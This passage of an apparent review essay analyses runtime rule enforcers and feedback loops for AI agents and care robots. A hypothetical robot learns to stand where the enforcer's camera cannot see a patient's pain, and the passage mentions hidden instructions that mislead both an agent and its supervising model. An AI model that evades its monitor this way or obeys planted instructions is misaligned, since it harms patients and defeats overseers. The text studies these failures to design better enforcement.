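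A rule about misplacing a lighted candle failed in the same tests because it didn't check whether the robot was holding one, which depends on the robot's earlier actions. To apply such a rule, the enforcer needs a record of past actions. AgentSpec can supply one because its formal definition gives each check access to the agent's history. Someone still has to anticipate which past actions matter. An agent with 20 tools can make 8,000 different sequences of three calls, and each call can have countless different arguments.

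Some rules need only a running total. If transfers above 500 dollars require approval, an agent can still make ten transfers of 100 dollars without approval. A daily limit on the total closes this gap if the total is preserved when the agent restarts.

Data is harder to track than money. An agent that is allowed to read patient records, write files and upload files can summarise a record in a file and upload it to a public website, and each action is permitted. The uploaded text may share no phrase with the record.

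An enforcer could treat everything the agent writes after reading a record as if it may contain private data, and require approval for any later message or upload. This rule is simple and doesn't depend on a classifier, but an agent that reads one record in the morning would need approval to order lunch from a caterer in the afternoon. A hospital could avoid most of these interruptions by giving one agent access to the records and another access to the internet, with an enforcer checking whatever passes between them.

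### A loop that improves an agent

A MAPE loop around an AI agent can serve purposes other than enforcement. In *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025) used one to improve an assistant that answers questions for more than 30,000 NVIDIA employees. A data flywheel is a cycle in which people's use of a product supplies the data for improving it.

In the monitoring step, the system collected users' ratings, including 495 negative ones over three months. In the analysis step, the team found that the assistant had sent 26 of the 495 negatively rated questions to the wrong specialist component. For example, a question about vacation days in Canada went to the component for public holidays. The assistant had also reworded an estimated 3.2 percent of the questions incorrectly. In the planning step, the team prepared training examples, and in the execution step it trained smaller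 models and put them into use.

A model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) chose the specialist component with 96 percent accuracy, matching a model with 70 billion, and response time fell from 0.26 to 0.08 seconds. Accuracy in rewording questions rose from 73.8 to 77.5 percent, but this result is weaker evidence because the team used a larger model to generate the 5,000 training and test examples from only four real mistakes.

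This loop could not stop a wrong answer. The employee who asked about vacation days had already received a useless reply by the time it was used to develop the next version. That is acceptable for a chatbot about company policy, but an enforcer around a care robot has to prevent the first overdose, because learning from it afterward does not protect that patient.

User ratings are also a poor guide to whether an agent obeys rules. An employee who asks for a colleague's salary and gets it may well give a positive rating. A loop that trained the agent on such ratings could make it more helpful but less likely to obey rules, so an agent trained this way still needs an enforcer. Someone should also rerun the enforcer's tests after each update to the agent, because the new version may phrase its messages or combine its tools differently.

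The project also shows how unreliable a model can be as a judge. Shukla and colleagues used a language model to find questions sent to the wrong component. It flagged 140, of which 32 were real errors. The paper reports that the judge detected errors at a rate of 77 percent, but by these counts 77 percent is the share of flags that were false alarms. Experts corrected the flags before training, so the mistakes only wasted time. An enforcer that acted on each flag immediately would have intervened unnecessarily 108 times.

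### AI models inside the manager

The idea of replacing part of the loop with a trained model predates today's language models. *Self-Adaptive Large Language Model (LLM)-Based Multiagent Systems* (2023) describes an earlier design by Nascimento and Lucena in which a neural network replaced both analysis and planning. The network took sensor readings as input and sent its output to the effectors.

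In *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed what newer models could contribute to each step of the MAPE-K loop. They found little work in conferences and journals on self-adaptive systems, and drew much of their material from neighbouring fields.

| Step | Possible uses of a generative model |
|---|---|
| Monitor | Turn free-text logs into structured records, detect anomalies, forecast or fill in missing readings |
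| Analyse and plan | Reason from documents such as software manuals, compare the views of several models with different roles, learn from failed attempts |
| Execute | Turn images and instructions directly into a robot's movements |
| Knowledge | Build a model of the system, translate written descriptions into a formal language |

The safest of these uses for an enforcer is translating descriptions into a formal language, because the model finishes before the enforcer starts. People can then test the resulting rule as they would one written by a colleague.

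AgentSpec tested this with OpenAI's o1, the leading model at the time. Its rules flagged 87.26 percent of the risky programs in the test set, but some covered only the files that had appeared in its examples and missed similar ones. For the household robot, the paper reports a precision of 95.56 percent and a recall of 70.96 percent. By the usual definitions, nearly all the tasks that the rules blocked were dangerous, but the rules missed about three in ten dangerous tasks. One rule banned pouring altogether, which would prevent spills on a laptop but also stop the robot from watering houseplants. A newer model would probably do better. More importantly, the researchers could find these faults by reading and testing the rules.

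### POLARIS

Pandey, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *POLARIS*, put language models into the running loop. POLARIS is a manager that tunes performance, not an enforcer. One of its two test systems is SWIM, a simulated website. The manager can add or remove servers, and it can turn down a "dimmer", which sets how often the site includes optional content such as recommendations. Suppose traffic rises suddenly:

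1. The average response time reaches 900 milliseconds, above a critical threshold of 750. A fast controller with fixed rules lowers the dimmer to 70 percent. No language model takes part.
2. Once the site is stable, a language model called the reasoner looks for a way to restore the optional content. It consults a record of past events and considers adding a server.
3. The reasoner tests this idea on a predictive model of the website, which forecasts that the response time would stay below the threshold.
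4. A verifier checks the plan against fixed limits, such as a maximum of three servers. If the plan complies, POLARIS carries it out.
5. A second language model, the meta-learner, reviews the history from time to time. It may lower the server load that the reasoner treats as dangerous from 90 to 80 percent, so that the reasoner adds servers earlier.

The researchers scored each manager with a utility function that rewards serving content on time and at low cost. Cobra and PLA are earlier managers that plan ahead with mathematical models, and their figures come from a previous study.

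| Manager | Optional content served | Late responses | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWIM's better built-in rule set | 91.1% | 28.8% | 2,647 |
| PLA | 69.1% | 0.6% | 5,306 |
| Cobra | 89.0% | 3.3% | 5,378 |
| POLARIS with GPT-5 | 95.1% | 6.2% | 5,445 |
| POLARIS with Gemini Flash | 94.4% | 6.0% | 5,294 |
| The same, without the meta-learner | 89.3% | 18.2% | 3,904 |

POLARIS's best version scored 1.3 percent higher than Cobra, but almost twice as many of its responses were late. Pandey and colleagues claim that POLARIS had fewer late responses than the earlier managers, but this is true only in comparison with SWIM's built-in rules. For a website, accepting some delay in exchange for more content may be sensible. Someone building an enforcer with a rule against late responses would have to prefer PLA.

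The models saved a good deal of design work, since POLARIS performed almost as well as the best mathematical managers using written instructions instead of detailed equations. On the second test system, which switches between image-recognition models, it cut the median response time from 0.132 to 0.096 seconds and made 112 switches, compared with 865 for an earlier manager. The average confidence of the recognition models fell from 0.729 to 0.688.

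The fixed rules in POLARIS's fast controller also contributed a lot. In a version that received its data directly instead of requesting it through tools, removing that controller raised late responses from 5.7 to 12.0 percent. The reasoner is too slow to replace it, averaging 7.6 seconds per decision. If the delivery robot's enforcer took that long, its safe region at 1 metre per second would have to end about 9.5 metres from the stairs instead of 2.

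### What a model's judgement costs an enforcer

Even a faster model would be hard to verify. An eight-row truth table was enough to find the error in the care robot's exercise rule that left some injured patients without help. Nobody can draw up such a table for a language model that reads a description of the patient and decides what to do. Testers can try thousands of descriptions, but a slightly different wording may still produce a different decision. Pandey and colleagues found little variation in results across three runs of POLARIS, which is reassuring about the totals, but an enforcer has to be right about each patient. Pandey and colleagues leave open which new forms of assurance a language model's reasoning needs.

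POLARIS's verifier restores some certainty because it blocks any plan that breaks a fixed limit. But a verifier can only reject what the reasoner proposes. That may be enough when the care robot's rules forbid an action, but not when they require one. If the robot must alert the nurse and the reasoner proposes nothing, the verifier has nothing to reject and the patient gets no help. Required actions therefore need a fixed rule that triggers them without the model.

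Camilli, Lestingi and Mirandola point out that the predictive models in MAPE-K loops can be inaccurate in conditions their training data hardly covers, which can lead to unsafe adaptations. They add a second loop that intercepts ineffective actions and uses them to improve the manager. Enforcers mostly act in unusual conditions, so a model's average accuracy probably overstates its accuracy when the enforcer needs it.

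A model that supervises another model is also vulnerable because it has to read text that the supervised agent wrote or collected. Wang and colleagues cite research in which attackers hid instructions for language-model applications in harmless-looking content. A web page that misleads the agent could mislead its supervisor too. A rule that checks a recipient's address against a list doesn't have this vulnerability.

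These drawbacks favour a narrow role for the model. It could translate a patient's complaint into conditions such as "has physical issues from the exercises", and a fixed rule could then determine the obligation. The model would still misunderstand some complaints, but the enforcer's log would contain the complaint, the condition and the rule, so a nurse could see which was wrong.

### AWARE and the case for a loop that learns

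Some researchers think MAPE-K is out of date. *Breaking the Loop* (Sanwouo, Quinton and Temple, 2025), a paper in a conference track for ideas and visions, proposed AWARE as its successor. Pandey and colleagues count AWARE among the designs that use AI to strengthen the loop's classical functions, and they want to go further than that. They consider the traditional loop reactive, in that it adapts the system but rarely learns from the result, and they describe its original form as largely centralised and sequential.

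The loops in this field's medical examples generally do not learn from experience. RSE's ventilator enforcer would correct its thousandth case of apnoea the same way as its first. A manager that tunes a website misses an opportunity if it does not learn. POLARIS's score dropped steeply without its meta-learner, which suggests how much learning can help.

Whether learning helps an enforcer depends on what the loop learns. If a care robot's enforcer learned that a patient's glucose usually falls an hour after exercise, it could predict the fall better, check more often at that time and act earlier. If it learned that nurses usually dismiss its alerts, it might stop sending them, which would change the rule it enforces. POLARIS's meta-learner can rewrite the reasoner's instructions and adjust the thresholds at which the fast controller takes over, so an enforcer built on the same pattern would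 need to keep its safety limits where the learning component can't change them.

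## The argument for keeping enforcement outside the system

Keeping safety limits where a learning component can't change them is one reason to put an enforcer outside the system it governs. The full argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can change a separate enforcer without rebuilding the system.
2. A separate enforcer is small enough to verify, whereas the system is not.
3. A separate enforcer works with whatever adaptation logic the system uses.
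4. Therefore, the best place to enforce rules that the system doesn't uphold itself is outside it.

De Sanctis and colleagues make the first and third claims for SLEEC@run.time, and the second is a large part of the reason for using a formal rule model. Even if all three are true, they don't by themselves show that enforcement outside the system is best, because they describe only one of the options. Designers could also build the rule into the robot's planner, train the robot to follow it, or stop the robot when it breaks the rule.

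### Changing the rules without rebuilding the robot

The argument for separation predates enforcers. In 2004, David Garlan and colleagues published Rainbow, a framework that adds an outside control loop to an existing system. Programmers had usually handled problems inside the application, with exceptions and timeouts. Such code can catch an error immediately, but it is specific to one application and poor at detecting problems that build up slowly or start elsewhere. Rainbow's loop uses a model of the system's architecture, meaning its components and how they connect. Mahdavi Hezavehi (2025), in *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems*, credits Garlan and colleagues with pointing out that such models are central to reasoning about system-wide changes.

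*Towards an MDD Based Framework for Self Adaptive IoT Applications Development* (2018) makes a similar argument for networks of connected devices. When programmers mix adaptation logic into an application, the logic depends on that application and is hard to maintain, extend or reuse. *Engineering Self-Adaptive Systems* concludes that feedback loops must become "first-class entities", meaning designers should treat them as parts of the design in their own right.

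The care robot's rule model, for example, defines "too warm" in one line, as 26 degrees or more. If a rehabilitation centre wants 24 degrees for its older patients, someone edits that line and uploads the model. If programmers had written the number into the code for greeting patients, closing doors and starting sessions, they would have to find and change every copy. If they missed one, the robot could close the door in a room that another part of its code classifies as too warm.

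In *Do external feedback loops improve the design of self-adaptive systems?*, Weyns, Iftikhar and Söderlund (2013) tested the general claim in a controlled experiment with 24 final-year master's students in software engineering. They compared designs that used external feedback loops with designs that used internal mechanisms. External loops could reduce control flow complexity (the branching in a program's logic) and the number of faults relative to program size, and they could improve productivity. There was no evidence that they reduced activity complexity, which is roughly the number of steps in a design.

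These results support premise one only indirectly. Simpler logic with fewer faults is usually easier to change later, but none of these measures shows how much work it takes to change a rule in a robot that is already looking after patients. The participants are another limitation. *Further Evidence on a Controversial Topic about Human-Based Experiments* (2025) notes that most controlled experiments with people in software engineering rely on students, which raises doubts about whether the results apply to industry. The results could overstate the advantage of separation, because professionals may cope better with tangled code, or understate it, because professionals work on much larger systems, where tangled code does more damage.

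There isn't much other evidence. *Claims and Supporting Evidence for Self-Adaptive Systems*, by Weyns, Iftikhar and colleagues, reviewed papers from SEAMS, a leading conference in the field, and from a related seminar. The papers mainly claimed that self-adaptation improves flexibility, reliability and performance, and paid little attention to the trade-offs. *An Introduction to Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, 2020) still listed evidence for the value of self-adaptation among the open challenges. Mahdavi Hezavehi cites a large 2023 survey that found that industry widely applies the principles of architecture-based adaptation. Wide use is some evidence that the principles work, but companies also adopt methods that don't work very well.

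The evidence also concerns a slightly different kind of separation. Weyns describes a "disciplined split" between domain concerns (the users' goals) and adaptation concerns (how the system achieves them). In his example, a health assistance system analyses patients' vital signs and may change their medication. An outside loop chooses which companies provide the services, to keep the failure rate and cost low, but it never chooses the medication.

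The care robot's enforcer does make choices about domain concerns, such as whether a patient with low glucose gets a snack. The split is therefore less clean than in Weyns's example, and changing a rule is more likely to require changing the robot.

The tiredness rule, a late addition to the care robot's set, is a good example. The rule takes two lines, and the robot could already encourage people. But none of the other eight rules refers to complaints of tiredness or a preference for silence, so somebody has to supply both conditions, and recognising a complaint means interpreting speech.

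So premise one holds for changes that use conditions and actions the enforcer already has. Other changes still don't require rebuilding the planner, but people have to write and test code to detect the new conditions or carry out the new actions.

### What verifying the rules leaves unchecked

A small rule model can be easier to verify than a robot. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield built an executable model of an "ethical consequence engine", a component that compares the likely results of a robot's possible actions. They used model checking, which checks every possible state of a model, to verify that the engine chooses actions that keep people from harm if it can. They intended the engine to connect to arbitrary robots.

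The engine's very simple rule language ranked individuals first and outcomes second, and its designers expected this to be inadequate for a home robot that has to weigh a person's privacy against the need to report a problem. The language also took its ethical priorities as given, so a verified engine would apply them correctly even if they were wrong.

De Sanctis and colleagues describe lighter checks for SLEEC@run.time. The tools run the model on random inputs, test whether its invariants hold, and look for typical mistakes such as rules that can never apply. The model is small enough to test more thoroughly. If each of its 23 clauses depended on one true-or-false condition, there would be 2²³ combinations, or about 8.4 million. At the rule server's average of 1.68 milliseconds per run, a computer could try them all in about four hours, but nobody can test a robot's vision software that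 exhaustively.

This advantage shrinks quickly as rules are added. With ten more conditions, the same exhaustive run would take more than five months, so testers would have to check the rules separately or in small groups. They would also need expected answers that don't come from the rules, which the 750 test cases didn't have.

A more serious objection is that a working enforcer needs more than a correct rule model. The table shows the parts that must all work for the enforcer to apply the care robot's rule about a snack for low glucose.

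| What people have to trust | Example of a fault | Would checking the rule model reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Smartwatch and robot's perception | The watch reports normal glucose when it is low | No |
| Condition processor | It compares the reading with a threshold in a different unit | No |
| Compiler that translates the written rules | It leaves out the exception for low glucose | Only if someone compares the model with the written rules |
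| Rule model | Two rules require opposite actions | Yes, if the checks cover that conflict |
| Server that runs the model | It runs a correct model incorrectly | No |
| Message channels | They lose the obligation | No |
| Obligation processor | It turns "approved snack" into the wrong item | No |
| Robot's behaviour manager | It accepts the task and never runs it | No |
| Configuration | An administrator uploads last year's rules | No |
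| Assumptions about the surroundings | No nurse is on duty to receive the alert | No |

The fault in the condition processor is easy to introduce. Laboratories measure glucose in milligrams per decilitre or millimoles per litre, depending on the country. A reading of 54 milligrams per decilitre equals 3.0 millimoles per litre, which is dangerously low. If the watch sends 54 and the programmer has set the threshold at 3.9 millimoles per litre, the condition "low glucose" stays false, and the robot tells the patient why it isn't time to eat.

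Mahdavi Hezavehi groups the sources of uncertainty in a self-adaptive system into its models, adaptation functions, goals, environment, resources and managed system. Checking the rule model addresses some of the uncertainty from the models and perhaps some from the adaptation functions.

For most entries in the table, a short list is still easier to check than the whole system. The condition processor's test for low glucose may be only a few lines long. A tester can give it readings just above and just below the threshold, a missing reading, and a reading in the wrong unit. Listing inputs that cover everything a learned planner might do would be much harder. Bonfanti and colleagues make a related point about their grey-box design, arguing that a white-box enforcer, which would use complete knowledge of the system, would be too slow and wouldn't scale.

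But the reply doesn't work for the perception software or the behaviour manager. Both belong to the robot, which according to premise two is too big to verify. For the snack rule, the robot has to understand a spoken request, find the right snack, drive to the patient and hand it over. People have to trust it to do all of that, however small the rule is. For a rule that stops a delivery robot near a staircase, they might have to trust only one distance sensor, a comparison and a brake, and engineers could give the enforcer its own sensor and a direct connection to the brake.

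Premise two is therefore much stronger for rules that stop an action than for rules that require a complicated one. A careful designer would also avoid saying "We have verified the enforcer", because that suggests every row of the table has been verified, when the tools have covered only one.

### Whatever adaptation logic the system uses

In one sense, premise three is true. The enforcer uses conditions and obligations that don't refer to how the planner works. If a company replaced the planner, the enforcer would still require a snack for a patient with low glucose.

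The enforcer does depend on the interface, which programmers have to write by hand for each system. A new planner that represents its tasks differently could therefore require new interface code even though the rules haven't changed.

A harder problem arises if the system learns while the enforcer is correcting it. For example, a robot might earn a reward for every exercise session that a patient completes. The enforcer suspends a session when the robot's camera detects signs of pain, and a suspended session earns no reward. The robot might find by trial and error that patients complete more sessions when it stands behind them, where the camera can't see their faces. The enforcer would then stop receiving the evidence it needs, and its log would record fewer injuries, even though nobody programmed the robot to hide anything.

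Learning to avoid corrections is sometimes desirable. If a delivery robot loses time whenever the enforcer backs it away from the stairs, it may learn to keep its distance, which is what the designers want. As long as the distance reading is sound, the robot can avoid triggering the correction only by staying away from the danger. The exercise robot, however, can learn to avoid triggering a correction while the danger remains.

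Neither De Sanctis and colleagues nor Bonfanti and colleagues tested an enforcer on a system that was still learning, so how often this would happen is unknown. The exercise robot is only an illustration, but a plausible one, because SLEEC@run.time takes its readings through the robot's own perception.

One argument for an external enforcer is that it checks conditions while the system runs, so it doesn't need to predict what the system has learned. If a care robot learns a new way to upset a patient, the enforcer responds as before, as long as it can detect that the patient is very distressed. This is an advantage over approving a planner once and hoping it doesn't change. However, it only works if the system can't influence the readings, so a separate sensor, such as a camera on the wall, would help more than a better rule.

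The other reply is re-validation, repeating the checks whenever the system has changed. Mahdavi Hezavehi describes ENTRUST, a framework by Calinescu and colleagues (2018) that combines modelling and verification, before and during operation, with assurance cases. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is fit for its purpose. For a care robot that learns, part of that evidence could be how often each rule applies. If the pain rule suspended 40 sessions a month before an update and 5 after it, while nurses kept treating the same number of sore knees, someone should check whether the robot has learned to stand where it doesn't trigger the rule.

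That comparison needs data from outside the loop, in this case the nurses' records. Premise three is reasonable if the comparison is made, but otherwise "works with any adaptation logic" means only that the software will connect and run.

### A one-line change to an ethical robot

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) warn in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* that a separate ethics layer needs to know what is good for people, and that someone could use that knowledge to harm them.

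The experiment imitated a shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two humanoid robots, each 60 centimetres tall, moved around an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres with two "buttons" marked on the floor, one of which was correct. The first robot played the human and didn't know which button to choose. The second played the assistant, which knew the correct button and had an added "Ethical Layer".

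About once a second, the Ethical Layer went through three steps:

1. It generated five options for the assistant: do nothing, go to the left button, go to the right button, point to the left button, or point to the right button.
2. It predicted where both robots would end up under each option. It inferred the human's goal from the direction of movement, and assumed that the human would go wherever the assistant pointed.
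3. It scored each predicted outcome and enforced the best option, provided that the best and worst scores differed by more than 0.2.

The score for each robot depended on its predicted final distance *d*, in metres, from the wrong button:

*q* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

A robot that ends up on the wrong button (*d* = 0) gets a score of about 0.08, and one that ends up a metre away gets almost 1. Vanderelst and Winfield then changed only the line that decides whose score counts. With *q*ₕ for the human's score and *q*ₑ for the assistant's, the three versions behaved as follows:

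| Version | Value to maximise | Human heads for the wrong button | Human heads for the correct button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | *q*ₕ | Points to the correct button | Doesn't interfere |
| Competitive | *q*ₑ | Goes to the correct button itself | Goes to the correct button itself |
| Aggressive | −*q*ₕ | Does nothing | Points to the wrong button |

This is more a demonstration than an experiment, since anyone who reads the formula can work out that a minus sign will reverse the robot's preferences. The "human" was also a machine that always followed the assistant's advice, while a real player who kept losing would presumably stop listening. But the demonstration does show that the prediction and knowledge needed to help someone are also enough to cheat them.

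Fixed-rule enforcers such as SLEEC@run.time don't predict what people will do, which leaves less to exploit, but they can still be dangerous. Someone could swap the two responses in the snack rule, so that the robot gives snacks to patients with normal glucose and tells those with low glucose to wait. The robot would put these orders ahead of its own plans, as it does with any order from the enforcer. The enforcer is useful because its rules are easy to replace and it has priority over the robot, but these features also make it a convenient target.

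### Whether building the rules in would be safer

Whether building the rules into the planner protects against harmful changes depends on who makes the changes. It doesn't protect against a dishonest manufacturer, who can change a line in the planner as easily as a line in a separate layer. Vanderelst and Winfield are mainly concerned with this case. They consider having each robot authenticate its ethical rules with a secure server and disabling the robot if the check fails, but they doubt that this would deter a determined designer or hacker. They conclude that engineering can't prevent unethical robots and that legislation has to.

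With SLEEC@run.time, an intruder on the hospital's network would only have to upload a new rule model to change the robot's rules, and De Sanctis and colleagues don't describe any authentication for uploads. If the rules were part of the planner, the intruder would need to alter and reinstall the robot's software, which is usually harder. But the hospital would also have to do this to correct a bad rule, which would delay the correction.

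The hospital can get most of this protection without giving up separation. It could set the server to reject any rule model that an approved person has not digitally signed. An inspector could then confirm that the rules in the robot are the ones the hospital approved, and could read all nine in a few minutes. This is much harder when the rules are scattered through a planner, and practically impossible when the robot has learned them.

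Honest mistakes, such as a misplaced minus sign, probably matter more than either kind of attack. Separation makes them easier to catch, because a tester can run the rule model by itself and would notice almost immediately that the assistant was pointing to the wrong button. Vanderelst and Winfield's experiment therefore gives good reason to control who can change an enforcer, but little reason to build the rules into the system.

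### What the alternatives do better

Building a rule into the planner is better when the system has to plan around it. Suppose a delivery robot is not allowed to pass the stairs, and that route takes 60 seconds while a detour takes 90. A planner that has the rule takes the detour and arrives after 90 seconds. If only the enforcer has the rule, the robot may drive for 40 seconds, get turned back, spend another 40 returning, and then take the detour, which takes 170 seconds in all. This assumes that the planner learns why the enforcer turned it back. A planner with the rule can also finish serving one patient before it leaves for another, whereas an enforcer can only interrupt. But a fault in the planner may disable a built-in rule along with everything else.

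Training is better for requirements that nobody can write down as conditions. A good carer notices when a patient who says "I'm fine" isn't, and adjusts their tone. No list of "unless" clauses will capture that, but a model trained on many examples might get some of it right. But people can't read what the model has learned in advance, or change one part of it without risking others. Subtraction is enough to check the time between two medicines, so it would be foolish to rely on training alone for that.

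Halting requires trusting the fewest parts. It takes one command, which engineers can often make independent of the robot's software. Anything more complicated is hard to justify for a serious danger if the robot can stop safely, as most robots on wheels can. For other robots, there may be no single substitute for stopping. Mahdavi Hezavehi describes work by Purandare and colleagues (2023) on small drones with three possible safety responses: stabilise and complete the flight, loiter in the air, or land on the spot. Choosing among them requires analysing the drone's condition and surroundings, so the designers still have to build an enforcer. Halting also can't satisfy a rule that requires an action, such as fetching a snack.

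### The form of the conclusion that survives

Designers can use both methods, building a rule into the planner and having an enforcer check it from outside. If the planner breaks the rule on one trip in 1,000 and the enforcer misses one violation in 100, both fail on one trip in 100,000, as long as their failures are independent.

The planner's and enforcer's failures often won't be independent. If half of the planner's violations come from a camera fault that also blinds the enforcer, both fail on about one trip in 2,000, fifty times as often as if their failures were independent. Giving the enforcer its own sensor would then help far more than improving its rules.

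The original conclusion, that neglected rules are best enforced outside the system, is too broad. An outside enforcer is a good choice for a rule that people need to inspect or change without rebuilding the system, if the enforcer can tell whether the rule's condition holds without relying on the software it is checking, and a simple correction is available in time. When the system also has to plan around the rule, the planner should have the rule too, and the enforcer should serve as a backup.

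The rule about medical data fits this description best of the care robot's nine rules. The hospital's records can supply the patient's consent and the visitor's authorisation, refusing to share a file requires no movement, and the rule may have to change whenever the law does. The exercise rule fits less well while it depends on the robot's camera. The rule about delivering meals on time belongs in the planner, where the robot can schedule its other tasks around the deliveries.
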